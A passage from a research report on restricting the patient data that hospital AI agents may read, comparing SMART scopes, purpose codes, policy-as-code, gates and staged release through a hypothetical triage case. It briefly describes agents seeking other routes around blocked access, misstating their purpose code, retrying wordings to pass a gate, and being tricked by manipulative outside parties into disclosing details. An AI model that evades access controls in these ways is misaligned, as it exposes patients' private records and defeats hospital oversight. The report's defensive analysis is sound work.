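The minimum also depends on the model. GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers to everyday requests after the search had deleted 85.7% of the personal details, while the search could delete only 19.3% for the smallest model. The details were things like names, places and dates, so the percentages don't measure how much clinical history an agent could do without. But if the same pattern holds for history, a hospital that switches to a better model should measure the minimum again and may be able to narrow access.

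An agent often discovers what it needs while reading. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) describes a system that works this way to predict outcomes such as heart attacks and readmissions from long records. The model retrieves some evidence and judges whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the model names one missing aspect and searches again. The system also searches separately for evidence against each prediction. Its average score was 10.76% higher than that of the strongest competing methods based on language models, though this gain comes from the whole design, not only the repeated searching.

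Cao and colleagues let the model decide when it has read enough, a decision that a hospital is supposed to limit under the minimum-necessary standard. Their system also favours records from the start and end of a patient's history, on the assumption that the onset of a disease and its latest state matter most. If Ms Brandt's record began in childhood, a letter from seven years ago might fall in the middle, which the system gives lower priority.

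A hospital can still use past cases to estimate the minimum for a whole task. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they reduced 972 variables to a small selection that predicted admission almost as well as the full set. Such a selection suits the average patient, so it may not suit Ms Brandt if her case is unusual.

### Ms Brandt's risk score

Doctors often estimate the chance of a blood clot in the lung with the Wells score, which *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* sets out:

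| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep vein, such as a swollen leg | 3 |
| A lung clot is the most likely diagnosis, or equally likely | 3 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 |
| At least three days of immobility, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 |
| A previous clot in the lung or a deep vein | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer with recent or palliative treatment | 1 |

Suppose Ms Brandt's legs look normal and the nurse thinks a panic attack is more likely than a clot. Her pulse of 118 gives her 1.5 points, and the earlier clot mentioned in the letter raises her score to 3.0, which moves her from low to moderate risk in the three-band version of the score. In the largest study of that version, 1.3% of low-risk patients had a clot in the lung, compared with 16.2% of moderate-risk patients. Those are averages, and 3.0 is near the bottom of the moderate band, so her own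 risk may well be below 16%.

The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* lists scores of 0 to 1 as low risk and 2 to 6 as moderate, which leaves out 1.5. *Ultrasound Images That Speak*, a case report on pulmonary embolism, puts a patient with 1.5 points in the low-risk group. That patient's points came only from a fast pulse, and the case shows that a low-risk score doesn't rule out a clot.

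Other ways of scoring her give the letter less weight. *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models* notes that researchers have validated the Wells score with both two and three bands. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* lists the cut-off for "not likely" as 4 points and gives two alternative rules.

| Score | Without the letter | With the letter | Does the band change? |
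|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, three bands | 1.5, low | 3.0, moderate | Yes |
| Wells, two bands | 1.5, not likely | 3.0, not likely | No |
| Revised Geneva | 5, moderate | 8, moderate | No |
| YEARS | No item for a previous clot | No item for a previous clot | No |

So whether the letter belongs to Ms Brandt's minimum set depends partly on which score the department uses. The letter could also affect the Wells score indirectly, through the 3 points given if a lung clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* points out that this item is subjective. A doctor who learns of the earlier clot might decide that a new one is at least as likely as a panic attack. Ms Brandt would then have 6.0 points, which counts as "clot likely" in the two-band version.

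These scores don't set a triage level. They guide the next steps in diagnosis, usually a D-dimer blood test and then a CT scan if necessary. ESI has its own rule for vital signs, and in the version that Srirag and colleagues gave their models, an adult moves from level 3 to level 2 if the pulse is above 100. On a strict reading, Ms Brandt is a level 2 before anyone opens her record. If the department leaves that step to the nurse's judgement, she could still be a 3, and the letter could decide her level.

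The Wells score needs only a yes or no on whether the patient has had a previous clot, not the letter, the date or the termination. In Ms Brandt's case, though, somebody has to read the letter to get the "yes", unless she provides it herself.

### What an average hides

Suppose a hospital tests its triage agent on 10,000 past patients, with and without access to old letters. For 50 of them, an old letter contains a fact that changes the right triage level, and the agent gets all 50 right with the letters and none without them. For another 80, irrelevant details in the letters lead the agent to the wrong level when it would otherwise have chosen the right one. Overall accuracy is 0.3 percentage points lower with the letters, so the hospital concludes that they don't help and blocks them. This raises overall accuracy, but 50 patients like Ms Brandt get the wrong level.

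A study the size of Xiang and colleagues' could easily miss such patients. If they were one in 200, its 1,500 cases would include seven or eight. Getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error for one-step retrieval. That method's loss of 0.7 points is also a net figure, so a few answers may have got worse and none improved, or many may have changed in both directions.

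Some errors also do more harm than others. If the 80 distracted cases are mostly patients whom the agent rated one level too urgent, the department gets busier. If the 50 are patients with clots whom it rated too low, some of them could die. Gaber and colleagues note that trauma systems aim for at most 5% under-triage but tolerate up to 35% over-triage. A hospital could likewise set a separate, much smaller ε for under-triage instead of using one margin for all errors.

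It could also report accuracy separately for patients with a history that bears on their complaint. Reviewers can identify these patients in past cases by reading the whole record, knowing the outcome. For breathless patients, they might find that a previous clot, heart failure and recent surgery account for most of the useful history. The hospital could then make that short list of facts available for that complaint. The list would still miss patients whose decisive fact nobody thought to include.

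### When history points the wrong way

A patient's history can also mislead. Ms Brandt's counselling notes might make a panic attack look more likely, which would be a dangerous mistake if she has a clot. In that case, withholding the notes would both protect her privacy and make triage more accurate.

There is some evidence that this happens with human staff. *Triage mistakes in the Psychiatry Emergency Room* (Andreu, Giménez-Palomo and colleagues, 2024) describes three patients whom triage staff at a Barcelona hospital sent straight to the psychiatric emergency room, although they needed medical treatment or a medical check first. One was a 27-year-old woman with a history of depression. Andreu and colleagues looked specifically for errors, so the cases show that such mistakes occur but not how often.

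Larger studies find delays, but the cause is less certain. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, a systematic review, includes a US study of 160 veterans with oesophageal cancer. The median time from the first alarming symptoms to diagnosis was 90 days for those with a psychiatric illness and 35 days for the others. Some of that delay may have come before the patient saw a doctor. *Depression is associated with longer emergency department length of stay* (Edmondson, Newman and colleagues, 2012) found that, among 120 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, those with depression spent longer in the emergency department. *Effect of charted mental illness on reperfusion therapy in hospitalized patients* suggests that repeated visits may lead staff to dismiss psychiatric patients early, without a full examination. None of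 these studies tested whether staff would have done better without knowing the psychiatric history.

They also concern people, not models. The nearest evidence on models is a study that Srirag and colleagues cite, in which language models rated patients from marginalised groups as more urgent when the clinical details were the same. Personal information that should make no difference can evidently change a model's triage. In that study it raised the urgency, whereas the worry is that psychiatric history lowers it.

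A hospital could test this on its own agent at little cost. It could run the cases of past patients who came in breathless or with chest pain, with and without the psychiatric notes, and compare the triage levels with the final diagnoses. The test would need to include patients for whom the notes mattered, such as those who had taken an overdose, because hiding the notes could harm such patients. For Ms Brandt, the letter suggests a clot and the counselling notes suggest panic. An agent with the whole record would read both, and none of these studies shows which would influence its answer more.

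## Limits set in advance: scopes, purpose codes and written policies

Before Ms Brandt arrives, the hospital has to decide what data a triage agent may open. It can list the permitted data in the agent's access token, label the data itself, or turn a written policy into rules that software checks. These controls are predictable and take little work to run because nobody has to judge each request. For the same reason, they can't allow for a need that the hospital didn't foresee.

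### What a SMART scope permits

SMART on FHIR is a standard way for a program to get permission to read an EHR through FHIR. Once a hospital or user approves the program, the server issues an access token, which the program must send with each request. The token's scope is the list of data types and actions it permits. HL7 also calls each entry in that list a "scope".

One example in HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities* lets a program read a single patient's laboratory results. Without the web address of the code list, the entry reads:

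`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

| Part | Meaning | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/` | The token covers one patient | `user/` for whatever the program's user may see, `system/` for a program with access of its own |
| `Observation` | The type of data | `Condition`, `MedicationRequest`, `DocumentReference` and others |
| `.rs` | The program may read and search | `c`, `u` and `d` for create, update and delete |
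| `?category=laboratory` | Only laboratory results | `vital-signs`, `social-history`, `survey` |

SMART's first version had no category filter, so permission to read observations covered all of them. Version 2 added one. According to *Helpful links*, a page from ONC, the US health IT regulator, federal adoption of version 1 for certified software expired on January 1, 2026. Servers can still offer broad scopes alongside the narrow ones. Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*, one server's documentation, lists a single scope for laboratory results, vital signs and social history, and another for clinical notes and attachments.

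US rules require category filters only for observations and conditions (diagnoses and other health problems). A draft of HL7's guide added further filters, but a participant objected that regulation didn't call for them. HL7's *FHIR 43761* records that reviewers accepted the objection with modifications, by 17 votes to none. Version 8.0.1 of the guide recommends but doesn't require a filter for clinical notes. Even with that filter, Ms Brandt's discharge letter and any counselling notes in her chart would fall into the same category.

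A scope can't specify how much data a task requires. An agent that needs one kidney value could use the laboratory scope above to read every pregnancy and HIV test the patient has ever had. SMART's format allows filters on other search terms, such as the code for a particular test, but servers don't have to support them.

The scope also doesn't state why the program is requesting the data, so a radiologist's request and a research project can use the same string. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data* points out that a scope also doesn't settle whether the recipient may keep a copy, send it to a model provider in another country or train a model on it. Health Samurai sells FHIR software, but this description is accurate.

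Even a precise scope helps only if someone chooses it. HL7 warns that users often approve every scope when they see a "select all" button. An administrator setting up a hospital's own agent may similarly grant every data type because nobody yet knows which ones the agent will use.

Agents that work on many patients at once need filters even more, because a single bulk export can cover tens of thousands of patients. In its *Comments on the HTI-5 Proposed Rule (RIN 0955-AA16)* (2026), SMART Health IT, the team that maintains SMART, asked regulators to make bulk exports support the same filters as ordinary requests. Without those filters, a quality-reporting agent that needs only last month's follow-up appointments may have to take far more data.

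### Purpose codes and sensitivity labels

HL7 has a separate vocabulary, *GeneralPurposeOfUse*, for the reason behind a request. Its nine codes are treatment, emergency treatment, payment, health care operations, insurance coverage, research, public health, marketing and the patient's own request. If the triage agent later reused Ms Brandt's letter to screen her for a study, the research code would distinguish the new request from the earlier one, and the server could refuse it.

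Purpose codes can't distinguish between two tasks with the same general purpose. HL7 defines treatment as the provision of health care and has no code for triage. The triage agent and the agent fetching a kidney value could both give "treatment" as their purpose, although only the triage agent needs the letter.

Labels on the data can narrow access further. HL7's *Security Labels*, part of a draft of the next FHIR release, describes labels for an item's level of confidentiality and for sensitive subjects such as HIV or substance use. Other labels mark data that the recipient must delete after use or must not reuse. A hospital can write rules that combine role, label and purpose. In a draft example from HL7's *Data Access Policies*, doctors may create, read and update data of normal confidentiality for treatment, while dieticians may only read them.

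Sensitivity labels work poorly for Ms Brandt's letter. According to HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy*, a sensitivity label depends on the information an item conveys. The letter conveys the termination, so a reproductive-care label would restrict the whole document, including the information about the clot. The label can also reveal what it is meant to protect, as HL7's *Security and Privacy Considerations* warns. A clerk who sees only a list of documents could guess a good deal from a seven-year-old letter marked "reproductive health".

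Labels also work only if the recipient obeys them, and HL7 says they work best where all the organisations exchanging data have agreed to do so. An instruction to delete data after use may even cover copies in an audit trail, which is another reason to store pointers in the log instead of text.

These ideas are much older than AI agents. In Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, two ancestors stand out. Hippocratic databases, named after the doctors' oath, attached purposes and consent to the data and enforced them when someone asked for access. Purpose-based access control compares the purpose of a request with the purposes for which the organisation collected the data. If P(d) is the set of purposes allowed for item d, and p is the purpose of the request, the rule is:

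allow access if p ∈ P(d)

### The requester states its own purpose

The weak point of this rule is p, because the server usually gets the purpose from the program requesting the data. If the clerk next door asks the hospital's agent about Ms Brandt, the agent can send the treatment code with its request. Treatment is an allowed purpose, so the purpose check will pass, as designed, even though the stated purpose is false.

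Disputes over the use of exchanged records have reached court. Epic accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic later dropped the claims, and SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). In another Epic case, GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. Neither source establishes that anyone sent a false purpose code. But if a company can't tell who retrieved records in its name, the purpose code in the request is poor evidence of why someone retrieved them.

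Regulators are adding human oversight. ONC has awarded a contract to oversee the data-sharing rules of TEFCA, the national framework for exchanging health records (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

Inside a hospital, the system that assigns the agent's work can supply the purpose of each request, as it would for the access log, and the server can ignore any purpose the agent enters. This stops an agent from relabelling its own request, but a clerk can still start a task under a false description.

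Stating a purpose in advance doesn't make it narrow. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) observe that companies tend to define purposes broadly, with phrases such as "improving services". They would prefer to tie data to the task a user has authorised, but it is hard to determine what data a task described in ordinary language requires. For example, "Check whether she can have the scan" might require one laboratory value or a history of every implant.

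### Turning a written policy into machine-checked rules

Hospitals already write policies for staff, and some of the sentences in them can become computer code. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated this translation. Their target was Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released. The process has four steps:

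1. Software derives a list of valid actions and fields from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model reads the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts Cedar rules.
3. A conventional program checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply. A second language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.
4. The first model revises the draft until it passes. A separate policy engine then tests each of the agent's tool calls against the finished rules.

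Language models write the rules, but the engine applies them, so an agent can't argue its way to an exception and the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. However, the formal checks show only that the rules are consistent and well formed. Checking whether they match what the hospital intended still depends on the second model's judgement or on a person who reads them.

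The health care test used MedAgentBench and an 88-rule policy from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. No hospital wrote that policy. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of the rules, and the other 38 came from an automated analysis of possible hazards. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through their Cedar version. Three of the resulting rules bear on scope creep:

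| Written rule | What Cedar tests | Times it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Use patient information only for patient care | If the call has a purpose field, it must read "patient care" | 2 |
| Retrieve only what is needed | The call may not ask for more than 50 items | 139 |
| One patient per session | The call must concern the same patient as earlier calls | 50 |

The last rule would keep the agent out of the record of Ms Brandt's mother without any judgement about relevance. The purpose rule has the weakness described above, since the tool call itself states the purpose. The rule fired only twice, perhaps because agents rarely stated another purpose, but that doesn't show that the stated purposes were true.

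In one set of 300 runs, the Cedar rules blocked 173. By Mondl and colleagues' counts, 94 of those 173 contained no attempt to change the record, so the rules stopped some runs that only read it. This contradicts their statement that such runs can't be blocked. The replay can't show whether a live agent would have narrowed its query and still finished the task.

Hong and colleagues tested live agents with hand-written checks for 23 of the rules. In the ordinary medical tasks, the share of runs that broke one of those rules fell from 23% to zero. Across their three benchmarks, the checks maintained or improved the rate of completed tasks, perhaps because an agent can see from a refusal what it needs to correct.

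### Why "minimise" resists a rule

Mondl and colleagues left out five of the policy's privacy rules because no test of a tool call could show whether the agent had followed them. These rules say the agent should refuse requests for patient information unrelated to care, not help to re-identify anyone, summarise information rather than reproduce it, avoid direct identifiers, and not paste whole records. The researchers describe all five as rules about what the agent writes, which would need another model to judge the text. That description is doubtful for the first rule, since the agent should refuse a request unrelated to care before it reads anything.

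The rule about reading, "retrieve only what is needed", was reduced to a limit of 50 items per call. Mondl and colleagues chose that number because legitimate queries in the benchmark were typically for 10 or fewer. The limit covers observations, conditions, medication orders and procedures, but not documents. Because it applies to each call separately, ten calls for 50 items each would all pass. A request for a single counselling note that the task doesn't need would also pass.

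Hong and colleagues explain this kind of substitution. A rule is verifiable if someone can tell from the agent's actions whether it complied, and words such as "necessary" or "private" leave too much undefined. A developer can replace the vague rule with a precise but weaker one. For example, an airline agent may be forbidden to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asks. The developer could block the agent's compensation tool until the customer types exactly "compensation". The block works reliably, but it also applies when a customer asks for "my money back".

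"Minimise" is harder than that because its meaning depends on the patient as well as the wording. A policy engine can compare 60 with 50, but it can't tell from the tool call what a discharge letter contains or whether that would change the urgency, so it can't decide whether the letter is necessary for triage. Lowering the limit from 50 to 20 doesn't help, because the unnecessary item may be the first one the agent opens.

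Hong and colleagues judged that fixed checks could enforce 34 (60%) of the 57 medical rules that could apply to the agent's behaviour, compared with 82% for an airline agent and 94% for an in-car assistant. The comparison is rough because models generated the medical policy. A hospital should expect a sizeable part of its policy to remain outside the code, and it should record which part, because a dashboard that shows full compliance with the Cedar rules doesn't cover the rest of the policy.

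### What a zero-trust deployment restricted

Other fixed limits apply to the agent's surroundings. In a zero-trust design, no program gets access merely because it runs inside the organisation's network. Maiti describes such a design for the nine agents at the healthcare technology company mentioned earlier. It has four layers:

- a sandbox that separates each agent from the rest of the machine;
- a helper program that holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never sees them;
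- a list of outside addresses that each agent may contact;
- marked-up messages that tell the model who sent an instruction and which text to distrust.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found four high-severity problems, all involving exposed credentials, on three of the nine machines. The company fixed them the same day. Another AI agent ran the audit, and its access to every machine made it the most valuable target in the fleet.

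These findings show that basic security was worth checking first, but the design does little about scope creep because none of the four layers limits which patient records or fields an agent may read. Maiti lists database access as a threat and mentions limits on rows and columns, but doesn't include them in the layers. An agent could therefore open Ms Brandt's counselling notes, and could send them to its model provider because the provider's address is on the permitted list.

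The evidence is also more limited than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March. The company was still moving towards the full four-layer version, so the audit doesn't show how well that version works.

### An allowlist for Ms Brandt's triage

An allowlist names what an agent may read and blocks everything else. A hospital could write one for the single task of proposing a triage level for an adult who is short of breath. The invented list below would produce these results for Ms Brandt.

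| Data | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age and complaint | Release | 36, short of breath |
| Vital signs from this visit | Release | Pulse 118 and the other readings |
| Current medicines and allergies | Release | Both lists in full |
| Coded problem list | Release | Her coded diagnoses, without the old clot |
| Contact and insurance details | Withhold | Closed |
| Counselling notes | Withhold | Closed |
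| Discharge letters and other free text | Withhold | Closed, including the letter about the clot |
| Other patients' records | Withhold | Her mother's record stays closed |

SMART scopes could enforce much of this list. The vital-signs scope, for example, would exclude laboratory results. But it would release every pulse reading in Ms Brandt's record, so other software would have to limit the agent to today's readings.

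The list still lets the agent see some sensitive information. If Ms Brandt takes an antidepressant, the agent could guess from the medication list what the counselling notes would have confirmed. If someone had coded the termination as a past problem, the agent would see it in the problem list even if it had involved no clot.

The most serious failure is that the agent doesn't see a patient's history of a blood clot. Unless the department strictly applies the pulse rule in the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the agent could conclude that a young woman has no relevant history and propose triage level 3.

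Adding discharge letters to the list would reveal the termination as well as the clot. Even a rule that released only sentences containing "clot" or "embolism" would reveal both, because one sentence mentions them together. The agent needs a new statement, such as "previous lung clot: yes", which a person or program must write after reading the letter.

The hospital could do that work before the emergency. The next clinician to read the letter for a good reason could add the clot to the coded problem list, and the allowlist would then release it at every later visit. This is probably the most useful solution, though it helps only patients whose records someone has already corrected. Letting the agent ask for the letter during triage would require a person or software to judge the request at the time, which a fixed list can't do.

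### How allowlists widen

People notice when an allowlist leaves out useful data. If an agent misses a clot because it couldn't read the discharge letters, someone will ask the hospital to add them. Few people complain about an entry the agent doesn't need, because patients and staff rarely see what it reads. Hospitals therefore get more requests to add data than to remove it, even if everyone acts sensibly.

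Scopes are technically easy to add, and HL7 advises that servers let programs update their original request to add or remove them. Mondl and colleagues warn from their field testing that developers may switch the protection off entirely if the rules are too tight. A hospital should therefore allow some exceptions, but keep each one narrow and temporary. After Ms Brandt's case, it could add discharge letters for breathless patients only, name the person responsible, and set an end date.

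Suppose staff add two exceptions a month. Without end dates, the list has 48 of them after two years. If each exception instead expires after three months unless a reviewer renews it, the number levels off. With r new exceptions a month, a term of T months and a share q renewed each time, the long-run number is:

exceptions in force = rT / (1 − q)

If reviewers renew half, this gives 2 × 3 / 0.5 = 12 exceptions. If they renew 90%, it gives 60, and the list would have about 34 after two years. An expiry date does little if reviewers approve nearly everything, as people tend to do with prompts they see too often.

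Reviewers need evidence to refuse a renewal. Rerunning past cases with and without an entry, as described earlier, gives better evidence than counting how often the agent opened each kind of data, because the counts will make every entry look essential if the agent reads whatever it can. A quarter's cases may be too few to show the value of a rare fact like an old clot, so reviewers should use several years of cases before dropping an entry.

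## Checks at the moment of each request: gates and staged release

A fixed allowlist can't account for requests that the hospital didn't foresee. A pre-execution gate checks each tool call the agent proposes, and allows or blocks it before the server returns any data. A hospital could use one to block the scheduling agent from reading Ms Brandt's discharge letter but let the triage agent read it when it affects how urgent her case is.

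### One request through a gate

The gate sits between the agent and the record server. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Kochar and colleagues regard its interceptors, which can observe, filter or change the traffic, as a core building block for limiting data to what a task needs.

Suppose a radiologist asks for Ms Brandt's latest kidney function, and the agent proposes to fetch all her observations:

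1. The program that runs the agent holds the call instead of sending it.
2. The gate receives the proposed call, the user's request, the tool's description and the hospital's policy. The hospital's own system adds the task and its purpose. The gate receives none of the data that the call would return.
3. A fixed rule or a language model decides whether the task needs the data.
4. The gate allows the call, blocks it or narrows it. Here it could cut the request down to the latest creatinine result.
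5. The gate logs the call, the decision and the rule behind it, even when it blocks the call.
6. After a block, the agent receives a reason. It can then ask for less, continue without the data, or refer the request to a person.

The narrowing step comes from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which also argues that filtering records after the agent has read them is too late. Filtering the agent's answer would keep Ms Brandt's counselling notes from the radiologist, but the agent would already have read them.

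Lee and colleagues recommend a logged override for blocked calls, because a block that no one can override may encourage people to work around the gate. The agent may also look for other routes, as OpenAI's agent did when the Medicare portal blocked it. A hospital gate should therefore count attempts to reach the same data and end the run after two or three.

### Three gates on the same 5,188 calls

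Lee and colleagues tested gates on calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy in their silent-access experiment. Of the 5,188 calls to the tool that returns identifiers, 1,356 came from tasks that didn't need identifiers and 3,832 from tasks that did.

The study compared three gates on the same calls, all proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek reviewed the calls itself in one gate, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them in another. Both models read the user's request, the policy, the tool's description, the proposed call and the agent's reasoning, but no identifiers. The third gate was a fixed rule that allowed a call only if the type of task required identifiers. The counts below are calculated from the study's rates.

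| Gate | Needless calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.885% (12) | 1.253% (48) |
| Different model | 0% | 0.574% (22) |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, about 465 of the 12,500 trials that needed no identifiers (3.72%) ended in silent access. The same-model gate reduced that to two or three trials. All 12 needless calls it allowed came after an instruction to ignore privacy rules, so a request that led the agent to make a needless call sometimes also led the gate to allow it.

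These results are upper bounds on how well such gates would work. Lee and colleagues gave both models the criterion they had used to label the tasks: block the identifier tool if clinical and laboratory data are enough, and allow it if the task requires things like identity checks or insurance details. The test shows that a model can apply a clear rule, but not that it can work out what a task needs. The fixed rule read the labels, so it couldn't make a mistake. For Ms Brandt's triage, nobody could supply an equally clear criterion without already knowing the letter's contents.

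The test also measured wrongly blocked calls only for plain and urgent requests, and it used calls from only one model. The different-model gate made fewer errors than the same-model gate, but this may be because Claude Opus 4.8 is better at this job, not because the two roles were separated.

The test also did not cover retries. If the same-model gate had an independent 0.885% chance of wrongly allowing each attempt, an agent that tried 20 wordings would get at least one through about 16% of the time.

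Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed rule is enough when the hospital knows the type of task. A model is necessary only when the gate has to infer the user's intent from free text. Using a model adds a model call and may add another company that handles the data. If a hospital's agents made 10,000 necessary calls a day, a gate that wrongly blocked 0.574% of them would block about 57 a day.

### AirGapAgent: one model selects, another acts

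An older approach selects the data for the agent at the start. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two language models. Before the agent contacts anyone, the first model reads the user's task and full profile and selects the details that the task needs. The second model talks to the outside party and receives only those details. If a restaurant asks for the user's medical history, the second model can't reveal it, however the request is worded, because it never received it. If the outside party has a good reason to want more, the user can approve the extra detail.

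The test used 20 invented profiles with 26 details each, and eight tasks such as booking a table or preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some of the outside parties tried to mislead the agent about the situation, for example by claiming that aliens had invaded and would attack unless the agent revealed the user's age. These tricks often worked on an ordinary agent.

The selection depended heavily on how precisely the user described the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave the selecting model only a general area, such as health, the share of private details withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. A hospital that gives its filter only "treatment" as the purpose would likely have a similar problem.

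In a hospital, the selecting model would withhold Ms Brandt's counselling notes to protect her from whatever the agent might do with them, but it would have to read the notes itself first.

### Privacy Conductor and contextual integrity

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, take the access decision away from language models altogether. Their design builds on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Five things describe a flow, and all of them have to fit:

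| Element | In Ms Brandt's triage |
|---|---|
| Data subject | Ms Brandt |
| Sender | The hospital's record store |
| Recipient | The triage nurse |
| Information type | A previous blood clot |
| Transmission principle, the terms on which the information passes | The nurse is responsible for her care |

If the recipient is the booking clerk who lives next door, the same fact about the same patient becomes an improper flow. The theory doesn't supply the norms, however, so Thornton and colleagues require an accountable person or body to write them. The gate then releases a document only if it passes four checks:

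1. The requester has an active role.
2. The role is valid in the current setting. A doctor doing administrative work, for example, doesn't count as a doctor.
3. The document's label lists that role as a permitted recipient.
4. If the document is about a patient, the hospital has assigned that patient to the requester.

The gate never reads the document or the wording of the request. The agent also has the same permissions as the person using it, so the clerk couldn't access Ms Brandt's letter through the agent. The assignment check would also block access to her mother's record.

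Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on all 2,520 pairings of 24 invented users with 105 invented documents. When a person wrote the labels, the gate's decisions matched the policy every time. This confirms only that the software works as specified, because the policy and the expected answers came from the same labels.

They then had language models write the labels in seven configurations. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the full list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. When they labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. A majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help. Thornton and colleagues argue that a document's text can show how sensitive it is but not who should receive it. Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' errors may be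 reasonable disagreements, but that doesn't explain why the models' labels changed between attempts.

A separate test used 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases. The most accurate model classified 87.8% of them correctly, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 that the law prohibited. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss these errors because prohibited disclosures were rare in the sample.

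Privacy Conductor's gate doesn't take the task as an input, which is a serious gap in a control on scope creep. A nurse's agent gets the same access to Ms Brandt's record whether it is fetching a kidney value or proposing a triage level. Like HL7's sensitivity labels, the gate's labels also cover whole documents, so they can't separate the clot from the termination in the same discharge letter.

### ToolMinimize: rewriting what the agent sends

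An agent also reveals information in its requests. Suppose the triage agent searches an outside database of medical research for "36-year-old, lung clot after termination of pregnancy, now breathless". A much less detailed search would return useful articles.

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, describe software that intercepts a call and rewrites its contents before it leaves. The software can remove a detail, make it more general, replace it with a harmless substitute, or shorten it. It scores each call before and after rewriting:

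privacy cost = Σ sensitivity × exposure × need

Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 4, exposure is higher for less trusted recipients, and need is 1 for an unnecessary detail and 0 for a necessary one. In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near their cancer hospital, and the agent sends the weather service the hospital's name, street address and postal code. With an exposure of 1, these details score 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Replacing them with "New York, NY" lowers the score to zero without changing the forecast.

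The score covers only details that the software detects. Its basic version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, so the true reduction in exposure is smaller than reported. It also needlessly rewrote 10% of a small set of harmless requests.

| Design | Test | Privacy gain | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent, from Bagdasarian and colleagues | Gemini Ultra, 20 profiles | Private details withheld rose from 94% to 97% normally, and from 45% to 97% under attack | Relevant details shared fell from 99% to 89% normally, and from 98% to 87% under attack |
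| Privacy Conductor, from Thornton and colleagues | 2,520 access decisions | No improper releases with a person's labels, 9 to 64 with models' labels | No proper requests blocked with a person's labels, 26 to 100 of 259 with models' labels |
| ToolMinimize, from Li and Xu | 307 live calls for privacy, 20 tasks for usefulness | Privacy cost fell by 81% to 92% | Every call kept its required fields, but 4 of the 20 tasks failed |

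The four failures were map requests from which the software had removed an address that the map service needed. In a hospital, ToolMinimize is most useful for limiting the data sent to outside services. It does little to limit what an agent reads, because a request for Ms Brandt's entire record may contain nothing more sensitive than her patient number.

### Staged release as an algorithm

A gate needs some way to decide whether an unforeseen item is necessary. Staged release makes the agent say what it is missing and how the answer could affect the patient's urgency. A version for triage could work as follows:

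1. Give the agent a small starting set, such as the patient's age, complaint, vital signs, medicines and allergies.
2. The agent proposes a triage level.
3. The agent lists the facts it lacks and the level it would propose for each possible answer.
4. If no answer would change the level, stop.
5. Otherwise, choose the question that could raise the urgency most, and try the least intrusive source first. That usually means asking the patient, then checking coded data, then searching the notes.
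6. Release only the answer, log the question and the source, and return to step 2.

Let D be the data released so far and f(D) the level the agent proposes from them. A question q deserves an answer only if

f(D + a) ≠ f(D) for at least one possible answer a to q

The process stops when no remaining question meets this condition. It also needs a limit, such as five releases or one minute. If the agent reaches the limit, it should propose the most urgent level that is still plausible and tell the nurse what it did not check.

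Judging one question at a time can make the agent stop too soon, because two facts may matter only in combination. In the two-band Wells score, Ms Brandt's fast pulse gives her 1.5 points. Either a previous clot or recent surgery alone would bring her to 3.0, below the cut-off of 4, but both together would bring her to 4.5 and move her into the higher band. The hospital should group facts that commonly matter together into a single question.

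Releasing data in stages can also make the model less accurate. Srirag and colleagues found that models tend to stick to their first impression when evidence arrives bit by bit. After each release, the software should give all the data so far to a fresh copy of the model as one complete case. The models in the study did much better with a completed record, but the study did not test this remedy.

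The process may stop early, since the facts that mattered for triage tended to come out first in the conversations that Zhu and colleagues generated.

### Ms Brandt, one question at a time

Suppose the department leaves the ESI's pulse rule to the nurse's judgement, and the agent proposes level 3 from the starting set. Ms Brandt is too breathless to say much. The log might then read:

| Question | Could an answer change the level? | Source | Result |
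|---|---|---|---|
| Has she had a blood clot? | Yes, from 3 to 2 | Ms Brandt | No clear answer |
| Has she had a blood clot? | Yes, from 3 to 2 | Coded problem list | No entry, so still open |
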